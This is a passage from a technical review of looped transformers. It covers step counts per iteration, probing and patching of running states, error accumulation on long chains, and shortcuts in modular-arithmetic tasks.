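Networks trained with the logarithmic budget solved 32-bit strings but nothing longer. The speed rule explains this when the number of iterations follows the same formula at test time. A 512-bit string gets 12 iterations, so the frontier would have to advance about 43 positions per iteration, more than ten times the learned speed.

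Bansal and colleagues' convolutional networks with recall were also trained on 32-bit strings but solved most 512-bit ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that convolution helps by limiting each position to its neighbours, which keeps distant parts of the string from interfering. In a transformer, attention has to ignore more bits as the string grows. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation, for example by restricting a looped transformer's attention to nearby positions.

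## How many steps a single iteration takes

On prefix tasks, the training budget largely determines how many positions a looped transformer solves per iteration, but training also scores every intermediate value. Following a chain of links is a stricter test of whether one iteration carries out one step, because training doesn't score the intermediate nodes, so the network can follow any number of links per iteration.

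In theory, the number of steps a looped network takes per iteration can vary. Le and colleagues describe a one-layer looped transformer, designed by Saunshi and co-authors, that follows p links through a sequence in ⌊log₂ p⌋ + 2 iterations. It needs five iterations to follow 8 links and eight to follow 64. Saunshi and co-authors also proved that a loop can reproduce written step-by-step reasoning at one step per iteration. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how many steps trained networks take per iteration.

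### Tied and untied networks on the same walks

Sesodia and colleagues trained networks without recall on walks of 1 to 15 hops around the 16-node ring, starting with single hops and gradually adding longer walks. They counted a run as successful if its accuracy reached 80% for every number of hops.

The first comparison was between networks that all had an effective depth of 32 but divided it differently between layers and iterations. The learning rate was 0.001.

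| Layers × iterations | 32 × 1 (untied) | 16 × 2 | 8 × 4 | 4 × 8 | 2 × 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs out of 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | at least 4 |

Effective depth alone therefore did not determine whether a network learned the task, although no network with an effective depth of eight or less succeeded.

Much of the gap between tied and untied networks depended on the learning rate. At 0.0003, the untied stack succeeded in four of five runs. At 0.0001, the untied stack and the 4 × 8 network each succeeded in only one. The untied stack also succeeded in two of five runs at the original rate when the training loss included the outputs of layers 8, 16 and 24 as well as the last layer. An untied stack can therefore represent a solution, but training finds one over a wider range of settings when the network is looped.

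Weight tying may not be the only reason. The looped networks also received a signal marking the iteration number, and their block's starting weights left its input unchanged. Without the signal, three of four runs still succeeded. The starting weights could have contributed more, since Kohli and colleagues found that similar ones made a large difference in their looped networks.

Both kinds of network did poorly on the ring of 32 nodes, where walking backwards is never a shortcut for walks of up to 15 hops. In three runs at a learning rate of 0.0003, the looped 4 × 8 network mastered walks of up to six hops in one run, none in another and one hop in the third. The untied stack mastered one hop in every run. The looped network's advantage on longer chains therefore comes from a single run.

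### The staircase of readable nodes

To see how the networks reached their answers, Sesodia and colleagues trained linear probes on the state just before the answer. The table shows the first layer at which the probes could read each node of a four-hop walk, in three runs of each network at the learning rate where both could learn the task. Each iteration of the looped network is four layers.

| Network and run | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Hop 4 (answer) |
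|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped 4 × 8, run 1 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Looped 4 × 8, run 2 | 8 | 13 | 20 | 24 |
| Looped 4 × 8, run 3 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Untied, run 1 | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Untied, run 2 | 17 | 25 | 29 | 30 |
| Untied, run 3 | 25 | 28 | 32 | 31 |

In the looped network, the nodes become readable in order over several iterations, a pattern the researchers call a staircase. In the untied stack, most of them become readable in a burst near the end. The probes read only one position, so the stack's first 24 layers may have prepared information about the ring at other positions.

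The steps of the staircase do not line up exactly with the iterations. In run 1, hops 1 to 4 appear one per iteration in iterations 2 to 5. In run 3, hops 2 and 3 both appear in iteration 3.

The researchers then used eight-hop walks to compare networks with more iterations than hops, the same number, or fewer. They included only runs that answered at least 95% of these questions correctly.

| Network | Iterations available for 8 hops | Observed progress |
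|---|---|---|
| 2 × 16 | 16 | About one hop per iteration in two of three runs, finishing by iteration 12 |
| 4 × 8 | 8 | Roughly one hop per iteration in all three runs, with a slow start and two hops in one later iteration |
| 8 × 4 | 4 | Several hops in single iterations in both runs, finishing in iteration 4 |

When the 2 × 16 network had more iterations than it needed, no further nodes became readable after the answer. Its third run did not follow the staircase pattern, since hops 2 to 7 never became readable even though it answered 99% of the questions correctly. In that run, the network may have stored those hops in a form that a linear probe cannot read, or used a method that does not pass through them one at a time.

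One run of the 2 × 16 network also provided the check on which direction the network walks. On a 12-hop walk, four steps backwards would have reached the same answer, but all twelve nodes on the forward route became clearly readable, while those on the backward route did not.

Sesodia and colleagues conclude that the number of available iterations determines how many hops the network makes per iteration. However, the networks also differed in block size. The 8 × 4 network made about two hops per iteration with eight layers, and the 4 × 8 network made about one with four, so both used about four layers per hop. The larger block may have made more hops because it had more layers. Separating the two explanations requires changing the number of iterations while keeping the block the same.

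They also did not run these networks for more iterations than in training, so it is unknown whether a network that takes two hops per iteration would still do so on a longer walk.

### Reading and replacing the state

Sesodia and colleagues first applied the logit lens to test whether the network uses the nodes that a probe can read. In one run of the 4 × 8 network, the output after iteration t was the node at hop t. The probability of that node rose from 0.53 at hop 4 to 1.00 at hop 7. The output layer gave almost no weight to nodes that the walk had already passed, although a probe could still read each of them for about two more iterations.

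This clear pattern appeared in only one run for each number of iterations. In the other runs, only the final answer ever appeared at the output layer, never the intermediate nodes. In the 4 × 8 and 8 × 4 networks, that answer became reliable only after the last iteration. The choice of readout therefore matters, which may partly explain why a logit-lens study of Huginn found little sign of step-by-step progress.

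The researchers used activation patching to test whether the state affects the answer. They paired questions about the same ring with different starting nodes, and copied the state near the answer from one question's computation into the other's. If the later iterations continue from that state, the network should give the answer to the question the state came from. On six-hop walks, two runs of the 4 × 8 network always did so when the state was copied after iteration 2 or later. A third run needed a copy after iteration 6, and a fourth gave the expected answer 97% of the time from iteration 2. The fifth, which was unreliable even without patching, gave it only 46% to 70% of the time.

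These results show that the copied state determines which walk the network finishes. A state that already held the final answer would have the same effect, so the results don't establish that the copied state contains only the current node.

A harder version of the test used two different rings and the same starting node. If the copied state contains only the node reached after three hops on the first ring, the remaining iterations should look up that node in the second ring and continue from there, ending at a node that combines both walks. Only one of the five runs of the 4 × 8 network gave this combined answer more often than chance, reaching 19% after iteration 5 compared with about 6% for guessing. No run of the 2 × 16 network rose above chance.

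The experiments therefore support step-by-step progress but not the simplest account of it, in which each iteration takes only a node from the state and looks up the next link in the input. The state may also contain information about the ring the node came from.

### The same block at different paces

Wu and colleagues kept the same two-layer block and changed only the number of iterations in training, to either eight or six. They then tested the networks on eight-hop questions about unseen rings of ten nodes and read the output after every iteration.

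The table shows the most common output's position on the ring. The positions come from the changes the paper lists, counted back from the correct answer at position 8. Each row describes separately trained networks.

| Iterations in training | Runs with this pattern | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 of 12 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 8 | 2 of 12 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
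| 8 | 1 of 12 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 | – | – |
| 6 | 1 of 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | – | – |

A network with six iterations for eight hops has to make more than one hop in some iterations. Most runs moved two nodes at a time and had an iteration left over. With eight iterations, runs most commonly made one hop per iteration, but others with the same architecture moved twice as fast and then stayed at the answer. The number of iterations therefore makes some speeds more likely but doesn't determine the speed. On prefix tasks, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that speed closely matched the number of iterations.

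The last row shows a network that changes pace partway through a walk, moving two nodes in each of iterations 2 and 3 and then one node in each of the last three. The remaining networks were less regular. In one, the output barely moved for five iterations and then jumped seven nodes. That network may have made earlier progress that its output layer didn't show, as happened in several of the runs that Sesodia and colleagues examined.

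Pretrained models also show that a block has no fixed number of steps per iteration. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (Jin, Deng and Wang, 2026) tested Ouro-1.4B, a language model trained to run 24 layers four times, on chains of program lines such as B = K and D = B, where the model must trace a variable back to its original value. It could reliably follow only about two lines, and further iterations barely helped.

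The researchers then froze the model and trained a small linear adjustment at the input of one layer. The number of iterations allowed while training this adjustment changed how far the model got in its first iteration:

| Iterations while training the adjustment | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines followed after the first iteration | 12.5 | 4.4 | 1.9 |

All three cases used the same frozen layers, so differences in block size do not affect this comparison. The pace also varied within a run. With the adjustment trained on four iterations, the model had followed 1.9 lines after one iteration, 7.1 after two and 17 after three. Attention reached further back along the chain in later iterations, so each one could cover more lines than the last.

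The number of steps per iteration also depends on the task. *SanSi* (2026) presents a looped decision model and tests it on chains of people who each say that the next person tells the truth or lies. With a threshold of 75% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, the model handled chains of 3 steps after one iteration, 6 after two and 11 after four. When it had to track objects as they changed places, it handled 2 steps after one iteration and 9 after eight. It therefore gained almost three steps per additional iteration on the first task and about one on the second.

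### Choosing the size of the next move

If the same parameters can advance either one node or two in an iteration, something else must determine the number. The block receives a different state at each iteration, and Wu and colleagues tested whether changing only that state would change how many nodes the block advanced.

In one experiment, a network trained with six iterations was given an eight-hop question. Before a seventh iteration, a learned linear map J was applied to the state, so the update became h(7) = F(J(h(6))). One version of J was trained to move the output on by one node and another to move it on by two, while the network stayed frozen. J changes each position separately and cannot carry information between positions, so the frozen block still has to look up the links.

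On link patterns absent from the training data, such as rings, the one-hop map produced the correct node in 99.6% of cases and the two-hop map in 98.2%. Without a map, the network advanced one node in 48.2% of cases. The state at the start of an iteration can therefore determine how many hops the same block makes.

Wu and colleagues traced this choice to attention. The attention pattern determines how much each position draws from every other position, and the values are the content it draws. In one test, the researchers ran the network on two different sets of links and copied the attention pattern from the first run into the second. For example, if the first run is about to follow a link from node C to node D, and C links to E in the second set, copying the pattern should make the second run follow its own link from C and answer E. This happened in 77.8% of cases. When the researchers copied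 what the attention had retrieved instead of the pattern, the second run answered D in 80.9% of cases.

They then exchanged attention patterns between runs that used the one-hop and two-hop maps on the same input. With the two-hop pattern, the one-hop run gave the two-hop answer in 65.9% of cases instead of 0.1%. The reverse exchange raised the two-hop run's share of one-hop answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. The choice between one hop and two therefore depends heavily, but not entirely, on attention patterns. These figures are averages over three networks that the researchers selected because their outputs showed both kinds of move, so the results may not be typical.

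Ouro-2.6B, a larger version of Ouro, gave similar results on a task in which ten people pass a letter along. After light training on up to four passes, it answered none of 256 eight-pass questions correctly with its usual four iterations. Applying a single map before each of the last three iterations raised this to 251. Copying the attention patterns of 16 selected attention heads (parallel attention operations within a layer) from the last iteration, without the map, gave 248. These results show that four iterations can cover eight steps, but they don't show that the model extrapolates, because the map's training included eight-pass questions.

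### Why control fades

The maps became less accurate with repeated use. In the first network, applying the one-hop map before two successive iterations gave the correct node in 93.6% of cases. By the third use accuracy was 56.3%, and by the eighth it was about 10%, no better than guessing among ten nodes. The two-hop map's accuracy fell to 23.6% by its third use. The researchers had trained each map on states from the network's ordinary run, but the second and later uses started from states the map had helped produce.

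How well a map survived a second use depended on the network:

| Network's usual movement | One-hop map used twice | Two-hop map used twice |
|---|---|---|
| Two nodes, then one (run 6) | 93.6% | 68.0% |
| Two nodes (runs 3, 5 and 7) | 17.7–22.8% | 84.6–97.8% |
| Irregular (run 4) | 83.2% | 28.8% |

The three networks that usually moved two nodes at a time kept to two-hop moves much more reliably than to one-hop moves. The maps therefore seem to work best for moves the network already makes.

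Training the map longer did not remove the limit. Wu and colleagues trained maps to keep twelve other networks moving one node at a time for 16 iterations. On unseen eight-node rings, accuracy averaged 97.4% over iterations 9 to 16 but 35.1% over iterations 17 to 32.

The researchers also tested how training affects the available moves. They trained five pairs of networks on eight-hop questions with eight iterations. Both networks in a pair had the same starting weights and training data, but one was scored only on its final answer, while the other also had to output the next node after each iteration.

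| Scoring in training | Ninth iteration without a map | One-hop map | Two-hop map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | Stays at the answer | 66.5% | 50.5% |
| Every iteration | Moves on one node | 100% | 13.2% |

Scoring every iteration made the network reliable at taking one hop per iteration, but made it much harder to train it to take two. When run for extra iterations, a network trained only on final answers kept its answer, whereas one trained on every step continued hopping past it. Which is preferable depends on whether the user wants to keep the answer or continue the walk.

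### Tracing training influence to iterations

The measurements so far show what a trained network does at each iteration. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues, 2026) examines which iterations a training example affects.

The method builds on TracIn, an existing measure of how much training on one example helped or harmed the network's performance on another. TracIn calculates the gradients for both examples at several saved points in training and takes their dot product at each point, which is positive when the two examples would change the parameters in similar ways. It then sums these products, weighted by the learning rate.

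In a looped network, the gradient for the block's shared parameters is a sum with one term for each iteration. Kaissis and colleagues keep the terms for the test example separate. If I_t is the influence through iteration t, then

TracIn = I_1 + I_2 + … + I_T.

The separate values show when the influence occurs, and they can reveal early and late effects that cancel out in the total.

The researchers applied this to a parity network like those Fan and colleagues trained, with one layer, recall, and n iterations for n bits. It was trained on strings of up to about 20 bits and made no errors on 40-bit strings. On the alternating string 0101…, the influence of the training data rose and fell in a four-iteration cycle. The network's preference for the correct answer followed the same cycle one iteration later, and the state at the answer position cycled through four groups of similar states.

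This is what one would expect from a network that collects one bit per iteration, starting from the end of the string:

| Iteration | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit collected | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Running parity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The bit and the parity together form four combinations, which repeat every four iterations. A network that collected two bits at a time would repeat every two iterations.

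The alternating string is a weak test on its own because its parity depends only on its length and its first bit. A network that cycled through four states regardless of the input would show the same pattern. Kaissis and colleagues replaced the output layer with a table that assigned a parity to each of the four groups. The table was right on every alternating string tested and on about 93% of the ordinary 40-bit test strings. A network that ignored its input could not reach 93%, because it would end in the same group for every 40-bit string.

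The 93% figure covers only the state from which the network gives its answer. Showing that the network passed through the correct running parities on the way would require checking or replacing the earlier states on irregular strings. The influence values measure how well gradients agree, so they do not prove that removing a training example would change a particular iteration.

### What shared weights fix

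With tied weights, the same state and input produce the same result at any iteration, unless the network also receives the iteration number. But the state changes as the loop runs, so the number of steps an iteration takes can change too. The block may also stop working on states it never encountered in training, as the failure of the repeated maps shows.

Ten more hops therefore do not necessarily need ten more iterations. At two hops per iteration, five might be enough, while a network that stays at its answer might make no further progress. The pace has to be measured on the trained network, and predicting it beyond the training range requires measurements there too.

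## How a running value is stored and passed on

Liang and colleagues trained two small looped transformers to follow relations through a knowledge graph, then traced where the networks store the current value and how the next step accesses it. Only the prediction of the last entity is scored during training. The longest training inputs have 12 symbols (a starting entity and 11 relations), and the main tests use up to 29 relations.

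Both networks loop three layers and have no positional embeddings. The matched network follows Fan and colleagues' scheme, with recall and one iteration per input symbol, and answers at an end marker after the last relation. The decoupled network follows Kohli and colleagues' scheme, without recall, and answers at a padding position after the relations.

### One walk through both networks

Suppose a walk starts at entity 4 and follows three relations, from 4 to 7, 7 to 2 and 2 to 9. The matched network always stores the current entity at the end marker, while its attention moves along the list of relations.

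| Iteration | Relation that the end marker draws on | Entity at the end marker afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 7 |
| 2 | Second | 2 |
| 3 | Third | 9 |
| 4 | None left | 9 |

At the start of iteration 2, the end marker holds entity 7. Attention fetches the second relation, and the layers combine it with entity 7 to produce entity 2, which replaces entity 7 at the end marker. In the first iteration, the end marker does not yet hold an entity, so the starting entity has to come from the input.

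In the decoupled network, each relation's position comes to hold the entity that the walk reaches after that relation, so there is no single place for the current entity.

| After iteration | First relation's position | Second relation's position | Third relation's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | – | – |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | – |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 9 |

The second relation's position reads the 7 from its left, applies its own relation, and then stores the result, 2. Once the frontier reaches the last relation, the padding position can read the answer.

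The table shows one position per iteration for simplicity. In the actual network, the frontier moved about 1.5 positions per iteration within the training range and one per iteration beyond it. It was at position 5 after three iterations, 8 after five, 11 after seven, 12 after eight, 14 after ten and 16 after twelve. It had to move faster than one position per iteration during training because training allowed at most eight iterations for 11 relations. But the training loss did not require the relation positions to hold entities at all.

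### Evidence from decoding and state swaps

Liang and colleagues applied the logit lens to both networks on inputs with 14 relations, three more than in training. In the matched network, the lens gave the expected entity at the end marker in all 32 walks throughout the run, but almost never at the relation positions. In the decoupled network, the correct entity's peak probability at each relation's position averaged 0.95 to 1.00 for positions 1 to 11, and 0.90 to 0.92 for positions 12 and 13. These are peak values because an entity's probability can fall after the frontier has passed.

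To test whether the matched network uses the entity at the end marker, the researchers replaced the marker's state with the one from another walk. If the state supplies the entity, the network should apply the original walk's next relation to the other walk's entity. It did so in 100% of cases at hop 5, 93.8% at hop 11 and 95.2% at hop 14.

Sesodia and colleagues' networks, which read their links from the input, rarely gave this kind of combined answer. Here the network stores the facts in its parameters, so both walks use the same facts, which may be why the swap works so cleanly.

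A second set of swaps changed the relation positions and left the end marker alone. In the iteration that normally uses relation 6, the researchers replaced that relation's state with its state from a later iteration. The network skipped relation 6 and applied relation 7 in all 58 cases. In the opposite test, they restored the previous relation's state from the iteration that used it, and the network applied that relation a second time in all 58 cases. At relation 14, beyond the training range, these swaps worked in 91% to 93% of cases.

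The later states came from up to four iterations ahead, when the unaltered network had already moved on to relation 10, but the altered network still skipped only one relation. The state therefore seems to mark relation 6 as already used, so that attention passes to the next relation, rather than contain an instruction to go to relation 10.

These marks advance through connections between neighbouring relations. Cutting each relation's attention to the one before it, only past position 11, reduced accuracy on the later entities from 84.0% to 0.6%, while accuracy on the earlier ones stayed at 94%. Giving the end marker a state from a different iteration moved attention to that iteration's relation in only 0.9% of cases. The matched network thus keeps the current entity at the end marker and its place in the list at the relation positions.

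For the decoupled network, the researchers paired walks that had the same relations but different starting entities. From the third iteration on, they kept replacing the state at position 5 with the other walk's state. Position 6 then held the other walk's entity in 90.6% of cases, and the final answer matched the other walk's in 73.4%. The unaltered network was right 85.9% of the time, so the swap redirected most of the answers it could have. The same swap at position 12, beyond the training range, changed the entity at position 13 as predicted in 56% of cases.

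The copied state contains more than an entity. Even when the other walk had reached the same entity at position 12 by a different route, the swap lowered the correct entity's average probability at position 13 from 0.745 to 0.344.

The two circuits may not result from the two ways of setting the number of iterations, because the networks also differ in several other ways. For example, the network without recall has to preserve each relation at its position until the frontier arrives, whereas the matched network receives every relation again at each iteration.

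### Readable but not usable

The skipped relations show that a network can have the information it needs and fail to use it. The input listed relation 6, and recall supplied it again at every iteration, but the network still skipped it.

Liang and colleagues call a relation's state "live" in the iteration that normally uses it and "consumed" two iterations later. They averaged the difference between the live and consumed states over relations 5 to 11 to get one direction for each point in the block where they altered the state. They tested these directions at relation 14, on walks with 19 relations.

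| State given to relation 14 | Correct next entity |
|---|---|
| Live (unaltered) | 93.8% |
| Consumed | 9.4% |
| Consumed, plus the live–consumed direction | 93.8% |
| Consumed, plus a random direction of the same size | 9.4% |

The directions come from positions within the training range, but they fully restore a relation beyond that range. This is good evidence that the network reuses the same mark at later positions, although the directions were tested on the same walks they came from.

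In the decoupled network, the entities themselves go out of date. The researchers copied the state that holds the second entity of a walk, taken either when the entity first became readable (fresh) or five iterations later (aged), to the frontier during a single iteration. They then checked whether the next position applied its own relation to that entity. The table shows the correct result's highest average probability.

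| Position receiving the copy | Fresh | Aged | Aged, plus the fresh–aged direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.650 | 0.038 | 0.698 |
| 8 | 0.614 | 0.015 | 0.636 |
| 11 | 0.551 | 0.005 | 0.666 |
| 12 | 0.336 | 0.016 | 0.555 |
| 14 | 0.111 | 0.009 | 0.217 |
| 16 | 0.057 | 0.029 | 0.115 |

The entity could still be read from 96.9% of the aged states with the logit lens. Adding the average difference between fresh and aged states to an aged state made the entity usable again, and subtracting that difference from a fresh state reduced the score at position 5 from 0.650 to 0.031. Fresh and aged states also differ in overall size, so the average difference between them may not correspond to a separate "fresh" signal.

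The lower rows also show that the network becomes less able to reuse its rule past the training range. A corrected copy still works fairly well at position 12, just outside that range, but mostly fails by position 16.

Earlier iterations also have to prepare the position that receives the entity. When the researchers reset this position to its state before the first iteration, the score at position 5 fell from 0.650 to 0.057, even though its relation was readable with near certainty.

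Three more matched networks, trained on another graph, an arithmetic rule and a finite-state machine, also kept the running value at the end marker. In the first two, the live–consumed direction again restored the correct value, raising the success rate from 7.8% to 93.8% and from 17.2% to 90.6%. In the third, it restored the attention pattern, but the test did not measure the following step. In two more decoupled networks, entities also lost usability with age, though in one the aged entity was readable only 65.6% of the time. All of these networks are small, only one of each kind was trained, and the researchers had to estimate the directions separately for each.

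### Why a fresh state has to age

Zhou and colleagues tested usability differently, by freezing states in their finite-state-machine networks, which solve one position per iteration. They held each position's state fixed from the iteration when its answer first became readable, and let the other positions continue.

In networks that otherwise kept nearly all their answers, freezing each state reduced accuracy at the last position from 100% to 4.1% under one training method and to 6.3% under another. Freezing each state four iterations later left accuracy at 99.8% or above. Saving the readable answers outside the network, without freezing any states, kept almost all of them correct.

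This seems to conflict with Liang and colleagues' finding that fresh states are the usable ones. In one group of networks, position 3 was the first to fail, with accuracy dropping to 68% while positions 1 and 2 stayed correct. The only change in the states available to position 3 was that position 1 had missed one update. A possible explanation is that a state at position 1 that still looks fresh competes with the running value position 3 needs from position 2.

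These networks have no positional embeddings, so they could be using the change from fresh to aged to distinguish the latest value from older ones. Ageing would then be part of the method, like the mark on a used relation. Zhou and colleagues suggest that states might carry such timing information, but their tests cannot separate this from other explanations.

It is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers froze pixels in Bansal and colleagues' maze network, which does not need ageing to tell neighbours apart because its convolutional layers distinguish them by location. The network solved none of 32 small mazes when they froze each pixel at the iteration where its answer last changed, but solved all 32 when they froze each pixel four iterations later. Its states therefore also had to keep changing for a few iterations after the answers settled.

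Another experiment shows that passing on a value requires the right timing at both the sending and receiving positions. The researchers inserted a fresh state from another run at position 16, four iterations late, and the next position never adopted the other run's value. When they also reset the next position to its own earlier state, it adopted the value in 94.6% of cases. When they instead inserted a state that had aged for four iterations, it was just as readable, but the next position adopted its value in only 26.3% of cases with the reset, compared with 26.2% for the reset alone.

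Timing also limits which edits work in pretrained language models. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) found that Huginn carries content through all 16 of its iterations, but that edits to it take effect only within about two iterations. Ouro rebuilds its content in every iteration, so an edit has to be applied in every remaining iteration.

### Why very long inputs fail

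Both of Liang and colleagues' networks fail on inputs much longer than those in training, even with plenty of iterations.

| Relations | 11 | 19 | 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched, one iteration per input symbol | 100% | 70.3% | 1.6% |
| Decoupled, best number of iterations | 96.9% | 40.6% | 3.1% |

The second row uses whichever number of iterations gave the most correct answers, so a shortage of iterations cannot explain the decline.

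In the matched network, one cause is damage to the running state at the end marker. The researchers compared walks of 29 relations with versions cut off after 19. The first 19 relations have identical states in both versions because each position can use only itself and earlier positions. The end marker comes last, so it is the only shared position that can use the ten extra relations.

At hops 12 to 19, the long runs produced the correct entity 5.5% of the time. For each hop separately, the researchers then replaced the end marker's state with the one from the short run, just before the iteration that performs the hop. Accuracy rose to 83.6%, close to the short runs' 84.0%, and one head's average attention to the required relation rose from 0.06 to 0.43. The long runs therefore still had usable relations but no longer had a usable end marker state.

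A second cause is that the mark on consumed relations weakens further along the list. The average difference between live and consumed states, measured along a direction derived from relations 5 to 11, stays near 28 up to relation 15, then falls to 16.1 at relation 21 and 9.1 at relation 23. A simple classifier based on relations 5 to 11 distinguished live relations from unread ones about 99% of the time at relations 13 to 18, but only 49.8% of the time at relations 19 to 25, no better than guessing. Later relations in the input cannot cause this, because earlier positions receive no information from them.

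In the decoupled network, the entities became less distinct as the frontier advanced. On 512 walks of 29 relations, the average peak probability of the correct entity fell from 0.982 at hop 5 to 0.927 at hop 12 and 0.713 at hop 16. Passing the entity on also became less reliable, even when the current entity was clear. Among walks where the current entity had a probability of at least 0.8, the next entity's probability averaged 1.000 after hop 5 but 0.776 after hop 16.

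### Little repair after an error

These problems would matter less if the networks could correct their mistakes. Liang and colleagues examined what happened in unaltered runs of the matched network after the first wrong entity, excluding errors that occurred only at the last hop.

| | 19 relations | 29 relations |
|---|---|---|
| Walks with an error | 21 of 64 | 64 of 64 |
| Correct again at some later hop | 2 | 22 |
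| Correct from that hop onwards | 0 | 0 |
| Correct final answer after an error | 1 | 0 |

The task makes it hard to recover from a wrong hop. Each relation is a permutation, so it never maps two different entities to the same one. A network that gets one hop wrong and then follows every remaining relation correctly will still end at the wrong entity. To recover, it would have to redo the failed hop, but the end marker has already overwritten the previous entity.

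At the first error, the running state had mostly become indistinct rather than switched to another entity. The next output was the correct continuation from the wrong entity in none of the 21 shorter walks and only two of the 64 longer ones. On the longer walks, the most likely entity at the first error had an average probability of only about 0.035.

The decoupled network keeps earlier entities at their own positions, but they have aged, so the network cannot readily restart from them after a disturbance. Even a brief disturbance has lasting effects. Giving position 13 its own state one iteration too early reduced the peak average probability of the next entity from 0.777 to 0.040, and that of the entity after it from 0.723 to 0.067.

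A looped transformer can repair altered answers, but training does not reliably produce this ability. When Zhang and colleagues inserted another input's solved states into an A5 network's run, the network returned to its own input's answers at 99% of positions. A network trained on S4 kept at least 97% of the inserted answers.

### How small error rates accumulate

When errors persist, a walk succeeds only if every hop is correct. Let h_k be the probability of an error at hop k, given that all earlier hops were correct. The first hop is correct with probability 1 − h_1. The first two are both correct with probability (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2), and so on. The probability that all K hops are correct is therefore

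S_K = (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) … (1 − h_K).

Each h_k takes the earlier hops into account, so the product does not assume that errors at different hops are independent. If the error rate is h at every hop, the product becomes (1 − h)^K. With a 1% error rate and 50 hops, it is 0.99^50, or about 60.5%.

| Error rate per hop | 11 hops | 50 hops | 100 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.9% | 95.1% | 90.5% |
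| 1% | 89.5% | 60.5% | 36.6% |
| 2% | 80.1% | 36.4% | 13.3% |

A network can look reliable at its training length and still fail on long chains, even if its error rate per hop stays the same. Extra iterations don't help unless they correct errors from earlier hops.

For Liang and colleagues' matched network, this product is close to the final accuracy. Of the 64 walks with 19 relations, 43 had no error in the first 18 hops, and 41 of those ended with the correct answer. The product would be further from the final accuracy on tasks where different running values can lead to the same answer, because some errors would not change the answer.

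The error rate per hop rises with the length of the input, even for early hops, as expected from the damage to the end marker's state. The network got 43 of 64 walks through 18 hops, which corresponds to an error rate of about 2.2% per hop. If that rate were constant, about 34 of 64 walks should get through 28 hops, but none of the walks with 29 relations did. Their first error came at about hop 8 on average, well within the 11 hops that the network had learned.

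Solving much longer problems requires making fewer errors per step or correcting them. In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) used both approaches in a looped transformer that does modular arithmetic on graphs, where each value depends on earlier ones. The network converts its state into discrete symbols, which keeps the format the same at every depth, and has an explicit mechanism for correcting errors. The researchers trained it on graphs of up to 32 values and tested it on up to 128, counting a graph as solved only if every value was correct. It achieved perfect results on graphs several times larger than those in training. But they also gave it targets for the intermediate steps during training, whereas Liang and colleagues' networks had to learn those steps from final answers alone.

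## Correct answers without the intended steps

Solving much longer problems than those in training does not prove that a network has learned the algorithm. The network cannot have memorised the longer problems, because it never saw them. But concluding that it learned the algorithm also requires assuming that, because the answers depend on a chain of intermediate values, the network computed those values with a rule it can repeat. If so, it should cope with any other problem that the rule covers.

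A looped network can produce correct answers without carrying out the intended steps. In some tasks, the answer doesn't depend on most of the chain of steps. The network can also repeat a different rule that gives the same answers as the intended one on every problem like those in training. Looking directly for the intermediate values can lead to the opposite mistake, concluding that the network skipped steps it carried out, because the tool used may be unable to read the values.

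### When two running values lead to the same answer

One of the tasks that Liang and colleagues used is an arithmetic rule:

s_k = (s_(k-1) x_k + 1) mod M.

"Mod M" means the remainder after division by M, the modulus. With M = 10, the remainder is the last digit. In this example, the inputs are 7, 4 and 3, and the running value starts at either 3 or 8.

| | Start | After input 7 | After input 4 | After input 3 |
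|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 3 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Second run | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8 |

The two runs merge at the input 4 and stay together afterwards. A network could therefore give the correct final answer, 8, without distinguishing 3 from 8 or 2 from 7.

Each input multiplies the gap between the two runs, and the runs merge once the gap is a multiple of M. If the running values are u and v, the next input x turns them into ux + 1 and vx + 1, which differ by (u − v)x. In the example, the gap starts at 5, and the inputs 7 and 4 bring it to 5 × 7 × 4 = 140, a multiple of 10.

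With a prime modulus such as 11 and inputs from 1 to 10, two different running values always lead to two different answers, because a product is a multiple of a prime only if one of its factors is.

Liang and Pan (2026) prove in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* that an input x merges the running values into groups of size gcd(x, M), the greatest common divisor of x and M. With M = 10, the input 4 merges the ten possible values into five pairs, and the input 5 merges them into two groups of five. Some combinations of inputs produce the same running value regardless of what came before. An even input always produces an odd running value, and a 5 right after it always produces 6, so a network that finds a 4 followed by a 5 can ignore everything before them.

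A chain is called compressible if some different running values lead to the same answer once the remaining inputs are applied. Long chains with a modulus of 50 are highly compressible. If every input from 1 to 49 is equally likely, the product of the last 11 inputs is a multiple of 50 in about two-thirds of chains, and in those chains the last 11 inputs alone determine the answer. The last 19 inputs determine it in about 90% of chains. Liang and colleagues' standard training stops at 11 steps, so many of the longer chains in their tests need no more steps than the network has practised.

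### Prime and composite moduli

Liang and colleagues trained both their matched and decoupled networks with eight moduli and tested whether each extrapolated to longer chains. The second row of the table gives the share of inputs that merge any running values, assuming all inputs from 1 to M − 1 are equally likely.

| Modulus | 11 (prime) | 19 (prime) | 29 (prime) | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
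| Inputs that merge values | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% | 72% | 29% | 59% | 59% |
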